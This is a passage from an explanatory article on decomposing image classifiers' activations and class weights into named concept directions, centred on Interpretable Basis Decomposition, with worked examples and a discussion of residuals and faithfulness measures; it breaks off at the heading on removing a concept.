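# Explaining a network's activations with a fixed vocabulary of named concepts, and the limits on faithfulness

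## Activation vectors, concept directions and labelled vocabularies

A neural network that classifies photographs turns the pixels of an image into one score for each class it can recognize, such as "living room" or "zebra". The network works in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. The list that a layer produces for one image is an activation vector. Training determines how the network computes these numbers, and no engineer labels any of them with a meaning such as "sofa".

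Interpretability research tries to work out what trained networks compute. Some of its methods rewrite an activation vector, or the weights that multiply it, as a sum of named concepts such as "bed", "sky" or "striped". The names come from a concept vocabulary, a list that the analyst fixes before the analysis. A person can read and dispute a sum of ten named concepts, which she cannot do with two thousand unlabelled numbers. However, the sum is rarely exact, and the residual left after subtracting every named part can be large.

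### The last layer of a classifier

ResNet-50 is a widely used image classifier whose final block produces a grid of 7 × 7 positions with 2,048 numbers at each. Averaging over the grid leaves a single vector of 2,048 numbers. This is the activation vector of the penultimate layer, the last stop before the network scores its classes. Call it a. For each class k the last layer holds a class weight vector w_k, of the same length as a, and one extra number b_k, the bias. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, write the score of the class as

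score_k = w_k · a + b_k

where the dot means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. With only three numbers per vector, a = (2, 0, 1), w_k = (1.5, −1, 0.5) and b_k = 0.2 give a score of 3 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 3.7. The class with the highest score is the network's prediction.

The penultimate layer is convenient to analyse because the score is computed from its activations by this sum alone. Writing w_k or a as a sum of parts therefore splits the score exactly into corresponding parts. Decomposing an earlier layer's activations is not guaranteed to split the score this way, because later layers apply nonlinear steps.

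### From labelled examples to a direction

To find out what a layer's activations contain, a researcher can freeze the network, collect activation vectors, and train a separate linear classifier on them. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, named these classifiers probes and compared them to thermometers, which can measure many places without disturbing them. Their probes predicted the network's usual classes. In ResNet-50, the probes' error fell from 94 percent at the first block measured to 31 percent at the last. No layer can add information about the image that the layer before it lacked, so the error must fall because the layers rearrange the information they receive. Training pushes the network to make the classes separable by a flat boundary in the penultimate layer, and the earlier layers partly separate them.

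An analyst can use the same tool to look for a concept that is not one of the network's classes. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) describe the method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. For "striped", the analyst gathers photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs, runs both through the network, and records the activation vectors at one layer. She then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart and keeps its weight vector, which is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary in activation space and points to the striped side. Kim and colleagues call this a concept activation vector; the more general term is concept direction. The dot product of an image's activation vector with this direction measures how striped the image is. For some concepts, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough.

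The method assumes that the concept is linearly readable, meaning that a flat boundary can separate its examples from the rest. This holds better for some concepts and layers than for others. Kim and colleagues could read colours from every layer they tried, while objects and people became easier to read in the later layers. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used linear probes to read attributes of birds, such as wing colour, from an ordinary bird classifier. The probes got 9 percent of attribute labels wrong on average, compared with 3 percent for networks trained to predict the attributes. A probe may do poorly because the network lacks the concept, or because the network encodes it in a form that no flat boundary can pick out.

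Concept directions also overlap. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept* (Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas, 2023) illustrates this with "car" and "red". If the two directions are not at right angles, the activation vector of a car also scores as red, and the activation vector of something red also scores as a car. An analyst adding up the contributions of many concepts therefore has to fit them jointly to avoid counting some of the same evidence twice.

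The classifier's weights may not point in the direction in which the concept moves the activations. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) demonstrates this with artificial activations of two numbers each, where the concept shifts the points along the horizontal axis and unrelated noise moves them along another line. The classifier's weight vector tilts away from the horizontal because tilting cancels some of the noise. Fitting how the activations change with the label instead recovers the horizontal axis exactly. Classifier weights nevertheless remained the most common choice, according to *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025). The tilt does no harm when detecting a concept, but it matters more when rebuilding a vector out of concepts, since the direction that best detects "striped" may not be the direction in which stripes move the activations. When the vector being split is a class weight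 vector w_k, it is at least the same kind of vector as the concept directions, since both are weight vectors of linear classifiers.

### Readable is not the same as used

An accurate probe shows that a network's activations contain information about a concept, but not that the network uses that information to make its prediction. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of work on language models, Belinkov (2021) attributes this gap to the procedure, because researchers train the probe separately from the network and the network's original task plays no part in the probe's result. He describes an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data where every example had the same value of some linguistic property, which made the property useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations.

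Even an untrained network passes some tests of this kind. When Alain and Bengio put probes on a small network for recognising handwritten digits before any training, the random layers alone cut the probes' error from 8 percent to 2 percent. According to Belinkov, Hewitt and Liang tested probes on randomised labels that could be learned only by memorising. Linear probes tended to do much worse on these than on the real labels, which suggests that their accuracy reflects the activations more than the probes' own capacity. This control addresses the concern about memorising, but it doesn't show whether the network uses the information that probes find. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still urge care over what researchers conclude from the mere presence of information in a network.

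Koh and colleagues raise a practical version of this problem. Even if some combination of neurons in a network that grades knee x-rays predicts "the joint space is narrow" very well, it remains unclear how to alter the activations to change only that concept. Without such a change, it is hard to test whether the concept affects the grade.

### Where the names come from

A probe dataset is a collection of concept-labelled images used to learn concept directions or to fit an explanation. The best known is Broden, short for "broadly and densely labelled". Bau, Zhou and colleagues assembled it in *Network Dissection* from five existing image collections and added colour names automatically. Most of its labels mark individual pixels, but scene and texture labels cover a whole image.

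| Kind of label | Number of concepts | Average images per concept | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | street |
| Object | 584 | 491 | flower |
| Part | 234 | 854 | headboard |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | metal |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | swirly |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | pink |

These counts add up to 1,376, but the paper reports 1,197 concepts, perhaps because some words occur under more than one kind. The compilers merged labels so that each corresponded to an English word, ignored distinctions of position such as "left" and "top", and dropped any label with fewer than ten images. A black pixel in a region that one source collection labelled "left front cat leg" therefore carries the labels "cat", "leg" and "black". Much of the vocabulary describes rooms, streets and furniture, and it includes only what the original annotators thought to mark.

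Specialised domains need their own lists of concepts. CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, comes with labels for attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Koh and colleagues used 112 of these attributes and, because the labels were noisy, set each one by majority vote within a species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having black wings. The cleaned label describes the species more than the photograph, so a probe could do well on "black wings" by recognising crows.

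They used these labels to build concept bottleneck models, which first predict the named concepts from an image and then predict the class from those concept predictions alone. A user can correct a mistaken concept, which can change the predicted class. On the bird task, the best version misclassified 19.9 percent of images, compared with 17.5 percent for a standard network. These models learn the vocabulary during training. Decomposition methods have a harder task because they start from a finished network that was not trained to predict the named concepts.

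Hand labelling is expensive, and newer vocabularies often do without it. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) describes a system in which the language model GPT-3 writes the concepts for each class. A tool based on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, then links these concepts to image features. Concept names can also come from frequent words in image captions. But *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026) warns that concept labels from models such as CLIP can be unreliable for individual images.

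### Labelling a neuron, testing a concept, splitting a vector

If a network classifies a photograph as "living room", a researcher can use a concept from the vocabulary, such as "sofa", in several different ways.

Network Dissection, the method for which Bau and colleagues built Broden, would look for a single neuron that detects sofas. A neuron in a convolutional layer, the standard building block of these classifiers, produces a map of values across the image. The method runs every Broden image through the network, keeps the locations where the neuron's value is in its top 0.5 percent, and compares these regions with the pixels that annotators marked as sofa. It scores the match by intersection over union, which is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in either, totalled over the dataset. A neuron that scores above 0.04, a lenient threshold, counts as a sofa detector,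 but if several concepts pass, the neuron is named after the best match. Among neurons that people had found interpretable in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, human raters accepted 71 percent of the method's names, compared with 91 percent of descriptions written by people.

Two findings from that work are relevant to vector decomposition. First, a neuron that responds to something absent from Broden scores badly even if its meaning is clear to a person, so the vocabulary limits the result. Second, when Bau and colleagues randomly rotated that layer's activation space, which mixes the neurons but loses no information, the number of distinct concepts that had a detector fell by 80 percent. Labels for single neurons therefore depend on the axes that training happened to produce, whereas a concept direction can span many neurons and rotates with the space.

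TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), introduced by Kim and colleagues, measures whether a small step in the "sofa" direction raises the "living room" score, without examining individual neurons. For an image with activation vector a, the sensitivity is the dot product of the concept direction and the gradient of the class score at a. The TCAV score is the fraction of images of the class for which the sensitivity is positive. Any random set of pictures also yields a direction, so the researchers repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random images, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5. The test is much coarser in the penultimate layer, where the gradient is w_k for every image. The sensitivity is then the same for all images, so the score can only be 0 or 1, or undecided if w_k and the concept direction are exactly perpendicular.

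Unlike a probe's accuracy, a TCAV score depends on how the network computes its output from its activations. Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks trained with photographs that had captions, some of them wrong, printed in the image. They removed the captions to measure how much each network had relied on them, and the TCAV scores closely matched the results. But TCAV tests concepts one at a time. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) point out in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* that it can show that a concept is related to a prediction without showing whether the main concept is missing from the list.

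Splitting the whole vector addresses that gap. The analyst looks for concept directions q_1 to q_n and coefficients s_1 to s_n such that

w_k = s_1 q_1 + … + s_n q_n + r

where r is the residual. Taking the dot product of both sides with a divides the class score, apart from the bias, into one contribution per concept plus a leftover. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, "wall" contributes 24.8 percent of a "living room" prediction, "sofa" 9.3 percent and "table" 6.25 percent. Smaller named concepts make up roughly another 19 percent. The remaining 40.2 percent has no name.

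The named share is the fraction of the vector, or of the decision, that the named concepts cover, and it depends on what one measures. Suppose a class weight vector is (3, 4), the bias is zero, and the vocabulary contains only the direction (1, 0). The best fit is (3, 0), which leaves a residual of (0, 4), so the named share of the vector's squared length is 9/25, or 36 percent. For an image with activations (4, 1), the class score is 16, of which the named part contributes 12, or 75 percent. For another with activations (1, 3), the score is 15 and the named part contributes 3, or 20 percent.

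## Interpretable Basis Decomposition: a class score as a sum of named parts

The split of a "living room" prediction into wall, sofa, table and a large unnamed remainder comes from Interpretable Basis Decomposition (IBD), which Zhou and colleagues presented at the European Conference on Computer Vision in September 2018. IBD splits each class weight vector of a trained image classifier into a few concept directions and a residual, without changing the classifier's weights.

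### Learning a direction for each concept

Zhou and colleagues used only the object and part labels from Broden, because they wanted to explain the high-level features near the end of a network. An explanation from this vocabulary can contain "headboard" but not "pink" or "swirly". After dropping rare concepts, they had 660 left, with about 30,000 images for training and testing.

The last convolutional layer of an image classifier produces an activation vector at every position of a coarse grid, such as the 7 × 7 grid in ResNet-50. Interpretable Basis Decomposition shrinks Broden's pixel labels to this grid size, so that each position has its own labels, and trains a separate logistic classifier for each concept. The classifier for concept c takes the activation vector a at one position, computes w_c · a + b_c, and converts the result into a probability that c is present there. The method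 trains these classifiers independently because one position can carry several labels, such as "bed" and "headboard".

Most concepts are absent from most positions, so a classifier could get most of the labels right by nearly always predicting "absent". The researchers therefore used 20 negative examples for every positive one. They also ran five rounds of hard negative mining, which means retraining on the negative examples that the current classifier is most likely to misclassify.

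The researchers measured accuracy by mean average precision. Average precision measures how consistently the classifier for a single concept ranks true examples above false ones, and a perfect ranking scores 1. They tested four networks trained on Places365, a set of photographs sorted into 365 kinds of scene. The mean over all concepts was 0.625 for AlexNet and 0.691 for VGG16, the two older networks, compared with 0.784 for ResNet-18 and 0.804 for ResNet-50. The concepts are therefore easier to read from the activations of the newer networks.

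An average over 660 concepts can hide many poor classifiers. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained linear classifiers for the Broden concepts and adjusted average precision to compare rare labels with common ones. The concepts were much harder to predict than the Places365 scenes they are supposed to explain. In one experiment the explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. If a network recognises bathrooms more reliably than toilets, it probably doesn't recognise bathrooms by first recognising toilets. The comparison is somewhat biased against the concepts, though, because the concept classifiers used a network trained on ImageNet, a general collection of object photographs, while the scene scores came from a network trained on those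 scenes.

The final step in learning the directions is to standardise the weight vectors, since their size depends on how the training happened to go. Zhou and colleagues subtract a mean and divide by the length of what remains:

q_c = (w_c − w̄) / ‖w_c − w̄‖

Every concept direction then has length 1. The paper does not specify what the mean w̄ is taken over. If it is the average of all the concept classifiers' weight vectors, subtracting it removes whatever they have in common, such as a general response to objects. Standardising also drops the bias b_c, which set how strong the evidence had to be for the classifier to detect a sofa. In an IBD explanation, "sofa" can therefore add to an image's score even if the original classifier would not have detected a sofa in that image.

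### Choosing the concepts for one class

The next task is to rebuild a class weight vector w_k from these directions. Zhou and colleagues impose two restrictions to keep the result readable: an explanation should use few concepts, and every coefficient should be positive, because people find "this counts as a bedroom partly because there is no sink" harder to understand than a list of things that are present. Yeh and colleagues state the problem compactly in their review. Minimise

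‖w_k − (s_1 q_1 + … + s_n q_n)‖

with every s_i above zero and n no larger than some limit.

An exhaustive search is impractical, since there are about 10^16 ways to choose even seven concepts from 660. IBD uses a greedy search instead. It first tries every concept alone and keeps the one that leaves the shortest residual. It then tries each remaining concept alongside the first, refits all the coefficients, and keeps the best addition. It repeats this step to add more concepts, but it may miss the best combination because it never removes a concept it has chosen.

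Suppose, for example, that each activation vector has three numbers and that the class "living room" has the weight vector w = (3, 2, 6). The vocabulary contains two concepts, "sofa" with direction q_1 = (1, 0, 0) and "cushion" with direction q_2 = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Both directions have length 1, but they are not orthogonal.

For a single concept of length 1, the best coefficient is its dot product with w. This is 3 for "sofa" and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4 for "cushion". "Cushion" leaves a residual of length 6.12 and "sofa" one of length 6.32, so the search picks "cushion" first. It then adds "sofa" and fits both coefficients again. Matching the first two numbers of w requires

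s_1 + 0.6 s_2 = 3 and 0.8 s_2 = 2

which gives s_2 = 2.5 and s_1 = 1.5. The coefficient of "cushion" has dropped from 3.4 to 2.5 because "sofa" now accounts for some of the evidence that they share. The full decomposition is

(3, 2, 6) = 1.5 × (1, 0, 0) + 2.5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 6)

and the residual r is (0, 0, 6), since neither concept reaches the third number. A third concept with direction (0, 0, −1) could remove this residual entirely, but only with a coefficient of −6, which the positivity rule forbids.

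The size of the residual again depends on the measure. The vector w has length √(9 + 4 + 36) = 7 and r has length 6, so the residual has 86 percent of the length of w and 36/49, or 73 percent, of its squared length. Squared length has the advantage that the shares add up to 100 percent, because the named part and the residual are at right angles. The named part therefore makes up the other 27 percent. Plain lengths do not add up this way, since the named part (3, 2, 0) has 52 percent of the length of w.

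Each added concept makes the explanation longer and either shortens the residual or leaves it unchanged. The paper gives no rule for when to stop adding concepts, so two analysts using the same network and vocabulary could report different residuals for the same class.

### From class weights to one image

Taking dot products with an image's activation vector a splits its score into one contribution per concept, one from the residual, and the bias:

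score_k = s_1 (q_1 · a) + … + s_n (q_n · a) + r · a + b_k

The equation is exact for any set of directions, including random ones, because the residual absorbs whatever the directions miss.

Suppose an image in the example has activations a = (2, 1, 1) and the bias is zero. The class score is 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 6 × 1 = 14. "Sofa" contributes 1.5 × 2 = 3, "cushion" contributes 2.5 × 2 = 5 and the residual contributes 6, or 43 percent of the score. For a second image with activations (2, 1, 0), the score is 8, the concepts again contribute 3 and 5, and the residual contributes nothing. An analyst who saw only the second image might conclude that the two concepts explain the class completely. However, the residual is still 86 percent as long as the class weight vector, and it will matter for any image where the third activation is large.

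Percentages of a score need careful interpretation in real networks. Although the coefficients s_i are positive, the dot products q_i · a and r · a can be negative. If one part is negative, the others add up to more than 100 percent of the score.

The same arithmetic produces a heatmap for each concept. Because a is an average over the grid, each contribution is too, and the analyst can view it at each position before averaging. Suppose the first image has two positions, a left half with activations (4, 0, 0) and a right half with (0, 2, 2), which average to (2, 1, 1).

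| Part | Left half | Right half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Cushion | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Residual | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| Whole class score | 12 | 16 | 14 |

An older technique, the class activation map (CAM), displays only the bottom row, so it would show that the right half of the image matters somewhat more than the left. The IBD heatmaps also show that the named concepts account for all of the score on the left but only a quarter of it on the right.

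Some networks have several layers after the last convolutional one, so no single weight vector connects the activations to the class score. For these networks, Zhou and colleagues instead use the pooled gradient of the score, as in Grad-CAM. The gradient changes from image to image, so the analyst has to repeat the decomposition for each one. The parts add up to the gradient's dot product with the activations, which may not equal the score.

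### What the explanations look like

Zhou and colleagues open their paper with a photograph that the network classifies as "topiary garden". "Hedge" contributes 20.99 percent of the score, followed by "palm" (7.57), "tail" (6.60), "brush" (5.72), "sculpture" (5.17), "sheep" (4.53) and "flower" (3.44). The residual contributes 45.97 percent. "Tail" and "sheep" are plausible because gardeners often clip topiary into the shapes of animals.

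IBD can also be used to compare networks. All four networks tested used "shoe" for the class "shoe shop", but VGG16 also used "boot" and "price tag", while AlexNet used "glass" and "check-in desk". For one photograph of a recreation room with playing cards on the table, the explanations suggest how two networks might have gone wrong. ResNet-18 predicted "art school" on the basis of "hand", "paper" and "drawing", and VGG16 predicted "cafeteria" on the basis of "table", "chair" and "map".

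Other cases are harder to interpret. VGG16 correctly recognised a crosswalk with a contribution from "airplane", and a market with a contribution from "sofa". Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network may have been right for the wrong reasons. But the greedy search picks whichever direction shortens the residual most, so "airplane" could also be the closest match among the 660 concepts for some feature of crosswalks, and the explanation alone doesn't show which is the case.

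Authors tend to illustrate a method with its better results, so a random selection is useful. *ELUDE* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which introduces a related method, lists the six most important IBD concepts for each of six scenes chosen at random. For "jail cell" they are cage, toilet, grille door, vent, ticket window and water tank. For an indoor movie theatre they are silver screen, stage, television stand, barrels, TV monitor and seat. Most of these make sense, including "ticket window" for a jail cell, since ticket windows often have bars. "Barrels" is more puzzling, especially since it also appears in the list for "auditorium". The classifier for barrels may have learned to detect something that theatres and auditoriums share.

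### Splitting the activations instead

IBD splits the class weights and then applies the result to an image. One can also split the image's activation vector and then apply the class weights. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, take this second route. Their concepts are groups of directions that they find by clustering activations, without a list of names, but the same rule works for named directions. It writes

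a = t_1 q_1 + … + t_n q_n + (a part at right angles to every q)

and credits concept i with t_i (q_i · w).

For the image with activations (2, 1, 1), t_1 and t_2 both equal 1.25, and the part left over is (0, 0, 1). The two methods divide the same score as follows.

| What the analyst splits | Sofa | Cushion | Residual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class weights | 1.5 × 2 = 3 | 2.5 × 2 = 5 | 6 | 14 |
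| Activations | 1.25 × 3 = 3.75 | 1.25 × 3.4 = 4.25 | 6 | 14 |

Both splits are exact, and both leave 6 of the score unnamed. They assign different amounts to the concepts because the "sofa" and "cushion" directions overlap, and each method divides the shared evidence differently. If the directions were at right angles, the two rows would be identical.

The two methods can also disagree about whether a concept's contribution is positive or negative. For an image with activations (0.5, 1, 0), the class score is 3.5. Splitting the weights assigns +0.75 to "sofa" and +2.75 to "cushion", while splitting the activations assigns them −0.75 and +4.25. "Sofa" therefore counts in favour of "living room" under the first method and against it under the second, although the network, the image and the concept directions are the same.

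In IBD, q_i · a measures how strongly the image activates the concept's detector, and s_i measures how much that detector contributes to the class weights. In the other split, t_i measures how much of the concept's direction the activation vector contains after accounting for the other concepts, and q_i · w is the sensitivity that TCAV uses. Because IBD's directions are classifier weights, with the tilt described earlier, they are better suited to splitting class weights than to splitting activations.

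Rewriting the activations does not by itself determine how much credit each concept gets. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) also rewrites the activation vector in terms of IBD's concept directions when comparing IBD with its own method. But it credits each concept with the product of q_i · a and a second factor, which in the last layer equals IBD's coefficient s_i. In the worked example, the credits are therefore 3 and 5, the same as IBD's.

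### What the human raters judged

Zhou and colleagues evaluated their explanations with paid online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the first study, a worker saw one image and two explanations of the same prediction by the same network, presented as coming from "Robot A" and "Robot B", and judged on a five-point scale which robot was more reasonable. Each explanation had at most four heatmaps, reduced to masks of the top 20 percent of pixels, and the heatmaps could carry concept names.

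Workers compared IBD with CAM, Grad-CAM and an explanation built from Network Dissection's labels for single neurons. The researchers collected 200 comparisons for each network and pair of methods, from at least 40 workers. On average, the workers found IBD more reasonable than each alternative for all the networks tested. One worker preferred IBD for a locker room because the other explanation included things that do not belong there. Some workers preferred CAM's single heatmap because it was simpler.

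An alternative explanation, based on Network Dissection, treats each neuron as a concept direction. The class score is then exactly the sum of every neuron's activation times its weight, with no residual. But the sum is only as informative as the neurons' labels, and some neurons respond to several things or to nothing in the vocabulary. A small residual is therefore of little value if the other parts are mislabeled.

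The second study tested whether people could tell a better network from a worse one. Each worker saw the same method's explanations of two networks that had made the same prediction for the same image. One network was always ResNet-50, and the other was AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet-18 or a mirrored copy of ResNet-50. With IBD, workers tended to favour ResNet-50 over the three weaker networks and rated it about equal to its mirrored copy, as they should. IBD did better than CAM in this test and about the same as or marginally better than Grad-CAM.

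According to the paper's abstract, IBD generates "more faithful and interpretable explanations". The first study does not support "faithful", which means that an explanation matches what the network computes. The workers had no access to the network's computation and judged only whether the explanation seemed sensible. If VGG16 uses an airplane detector to recognise crosswalks, an accurate explanation would mention airplanes, and the workers would presumably mark it down.

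The second study comes closer, since ResNet-50 is the more accurate network, but its result could have another cause. The concept classifiers also work better on ResNet-50, with a mean average precision of 0.804 compared with 0.625 on AlexNet. ResNet-50's explanations would therefore name things visible in the image more often, and look more reasonable, even if they described the network's decision no better.

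Chormai and colleagues later tested IBD's concept directions on ResNet-18 and seven Places365 classes, taking the directions from CSAILVision's *IBD*, the code that accompanies the method. Each method in the test divided the evidence for a class into four components. They then removed the image patches most relevant to each component, filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels, and recorded how quickly the class score fell. A lower number means a faster fall, which indicates that the components pick out separate regions the network relies on.

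IBD scored 2.57, compared with 3.23 for random directions and 3.60 for a single undivided heatmap. The researchers' own method, which uses no concept labels, scored 2.16. Its lead over IBD is uncertain because the error bars are as large as 0.40. These scores are better evidence than the workers' ratings that IBD's directions are related to how the network computes its score. They don't support the names, because a direction labelled "airplane" would get the same result under any other label.

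### The 65.9 percent residual

Zhou and colleagues report a mean residual of 65.9 percent for scene classification on ResNet-50 and conclude that the concepts do not explain most of the network's behaviour. They attribute this partly to the limited vocabulary, but add that even a vast vocabulary might leave a residual, because a network may use visual features that correspond to no human concept.

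The paper does not specify which ratio the 65.9 percent is, or whether the mean is over classes or images. This matters because the residual in the worked example is 86, 73 or 43 percent, depending on the measure and the image. The researchers introduce the figure to examine the "magnitude" of the residual, which suggests the length of r divided by the length of w_k. But they also attribute it to "explanations", and the percentages in their illustrations are shares of an image's score.

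| If the 65.9 percent is the residual's share of … | then the named concepts cover … |
|---|---|
| the length of the class weight vector | 56.6 percent of its squared length |
| the squared length of the class weight vector | 34.1 percent of its squared length |
| the class score | 34.1 percent of the score |

If the last reading is right, the paper's illustrations are better than its average case, because the residuals for "topiary garden" and "living room" are both well below the average of 65.9 percent.

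A named share of 34 percent is more impressive if fewer concepts produced it, but the paper does not report how many did. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, ten random directions cover on average 10/2,048, or about 0.5 percent, of a vector's squared length. Picking the best ten from 660 random candidates would raise this to a few percent, while using all 660 together, with negative coefficients allowed, would cover about 32 percent. The named share would therefore be far above chance if it came from ten concepts, but close to chance if it came from hundreds. The "topiary garden" explanation has only seven named concepts, so a share far above chance seems more likely.

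Later work has sometimes reported the unexplained share as the explained one. Ramaswamy and colleagues write in a footnote to *ELUDE* that IBD can explain only 65.9 percent of the network's neurons. That figure is the residual, which IBD leaves unexplained, and IBD splits class weight vectors rather than explaining neurons. They cite it as context for their own upper limit of 78.0 percent on the share of a scene classifier's predictions they could reproduce with their probe images. Even the corrected figure would not be comparable, because the share of predictions an explanation reproduces is a different quantity from the share of a vector or score it names.

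## What it means for a decomposition to be faithful

Because the residual absorbs whatever the named parts miss, an exact sum does not show that the names are right. In the "living room" example, with weights w = (3, 2, 6) and activations (2, 1, 1), "sofa" and "cushion" cover 27 percent of the squared length of w and contribute 8 of the 14 points. Now take an arbitrary direction, (0, 0.6, 0.8), and label it "giraffe". Its best coefficient is 2 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.8 = 6, so

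(3, 2, 6) = 6 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) + (3, −1.6, 1.2)

"Giraffe" contributes 6 × 1.4 = 8.4 points and the residual contributes 5.6. Together they again add up to 14. The label is nonsense, yet it covers 73 percent of the squared length of w, far more than the two sensible concepts do.

In a real network a single arbitrary direction would cover almost nothing, but enough of them would cover everything. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove this for k random directions in a space of d dimensions. They fit the score w · a + b as well as possible from the k dot products alone, and show that the expected squared error is at most

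λ (1 − k/d) ‖w‖²

where λ is the variance of the activations along the direction in which they vary most. The bound falls steadily as k grows, and the error is zero once k reaches d. For ResNet-50, 2,048 random directions would reproduce every class score with no residual.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that if a network's activations lie in a flat subspace of m dimensions, m random directions can recover them exactly, even when the full activation space has more dimensions. They also tested models in which a new classifier is trained on concept scores computed from a frozen network's activations. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, concept lists from Broden and other common sources did only slightly better than the same number of random directions.

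A short list of concepts can also be unfaithful. *VLG-CBM* describes a system that labels training images with an object detector that looks only for the concepts assigned to an image's own class. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaced all the concept names with phrases such as "bird pizza" and found cases in which the system still predicted the right bird from one or two concepts, because the labels had leaked the class.

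### Faithful or merely convincing

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Its example is a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but wrong about the model, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

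Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that a test of faithfulness should not rely on people's opinions of the explanations, because people who could tell whether an explanation was right would already understand the model. They are also wary of tests that measure how well people perform with the help of explanations. A system could highlight random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, although the highlights have nothing to do with its reasoning. This objection applies to the study of Interpretable Basis Decomposition (IBD) in which workers identified the better of two networks.

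Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against judging faithfulness by correct labels, since a faithful explanation has to account for the model's mistakes. They expect every explanation to fail somewhere because it simplifies the model, so they recommend asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which models and inputs, instead of whether it is faithful.

### Measures that can fail

Researchers use several measures of how well named concepts account for a network.

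| Measure | What the analyst compares |
|---|---|
| Named share | The part of a vector or score that the concepts cover, with the whole |
| Class agreement | The class predicted from the concepts, with the network's predicted class |
| Output match | All class scores computed from the concepts, with all of the network's scores |
| Reconstruction | The activation vector rebuilt from the concepts, with the original |
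| Removal | The change an explanation predicts when a concept disappears, with the actual change |
| Completeness | The best possible prediction from the concept scores, with the network's output |

Class agreement and output match can rank two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a network gives "living room" a score of 5 and "bedroom" a score of 4. One explanation produces 0.6 and 0.5 for the same classes, and another produces 4.4 and 4.6. The first agrees with the network that "living room" scores highest, but its L2 distance from the network's scores (the square root of the summed squared differences) is 5.62. The second has a distance of 0.85, even though it scores "bedroom" highest. Some researchers compare probabilities instead of scores. *FACE* (2025), for example, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

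Reconstruction is a stricter requirement than output match. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, prove that

completeness error ≤ output error ≤ L × reconstruction error

where L is the largest factor by which the rest of the network can magnify a change in the activations. The errors are root mean squares over a set of images. The completeness error is the smallest output error that any function of the concept scores could achieve. If the concepts rebuild every activation vector perfectly, the other two errors are therefore zero.

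A poorly reconstructed activation vector can still give good outputs. Kůr and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-50, using five methods that find unnamed directions, with 5, 25 or 50 directions. At the penultimate layer, the output error was only about a quarter of the upper bound set by the reconstruction error, because most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that the last layer responds to weakly. A large residual in the activation vector may therefore hardly affect the prediction.

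### Completeness

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a completeness score to find out whether a set of concepts is sufficient for the network's predictions. They define it as

(A_c − A_r) / (A_f − A_r)

where A_f is the network's accuracy, A_r is the accuracy of random guessing, and A_c is the best accuracy achievable from the concept scores. To estimate A_c, they train a small network that turns concept scores back into activations, which they feed through the original network's remaining layers. If the network gets 80 percent of images right, the concepts allow 60 percent and guessing gives 10 percent, the completeness score is 50/70, or 71 percent.

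How much a concept adds to completeness can depend on which other concepts are in the list. In an example from the same paper, each of m concepts is present in half of the inputs, independently of the others, and the model outputs 1 if an odd number of them are present. Someone who knows whether each concept but one is present can only guess the output, so the completeness of that list is 0. Adding the missing concept raises it to 1. A vocabulary that lacks a single concept could therefore look worthless, even though the output depends on every concept in it.

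This formula measures accuracy against the correct labels, which Jacovi and Goldberg advise against. Suppose the network misclassifies 20 of 100 images, and the version that uses only concept scores misclassifies a different 20. Completeness is 100 percent, but the two versions agree on only 60 images.

Kůr and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing with the network's own outputs. They also allow any function from concept scores to outputs, so their measure depends on the information in the scores, not on how well someone decoded it. In the ResNet-50 test, retraining the final step reduced the output error by at most about 9 percent, so the original decoders had already extracted most of what the researchers could find.

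But greater freedom in the final step makes the names matter less. If a large enough set of random directions can recover the activations, that set is complete by this definition. Kůr and colleagues accept this limit and write that the meaning of the concepts must be evaluated separately.

### Removing a concept

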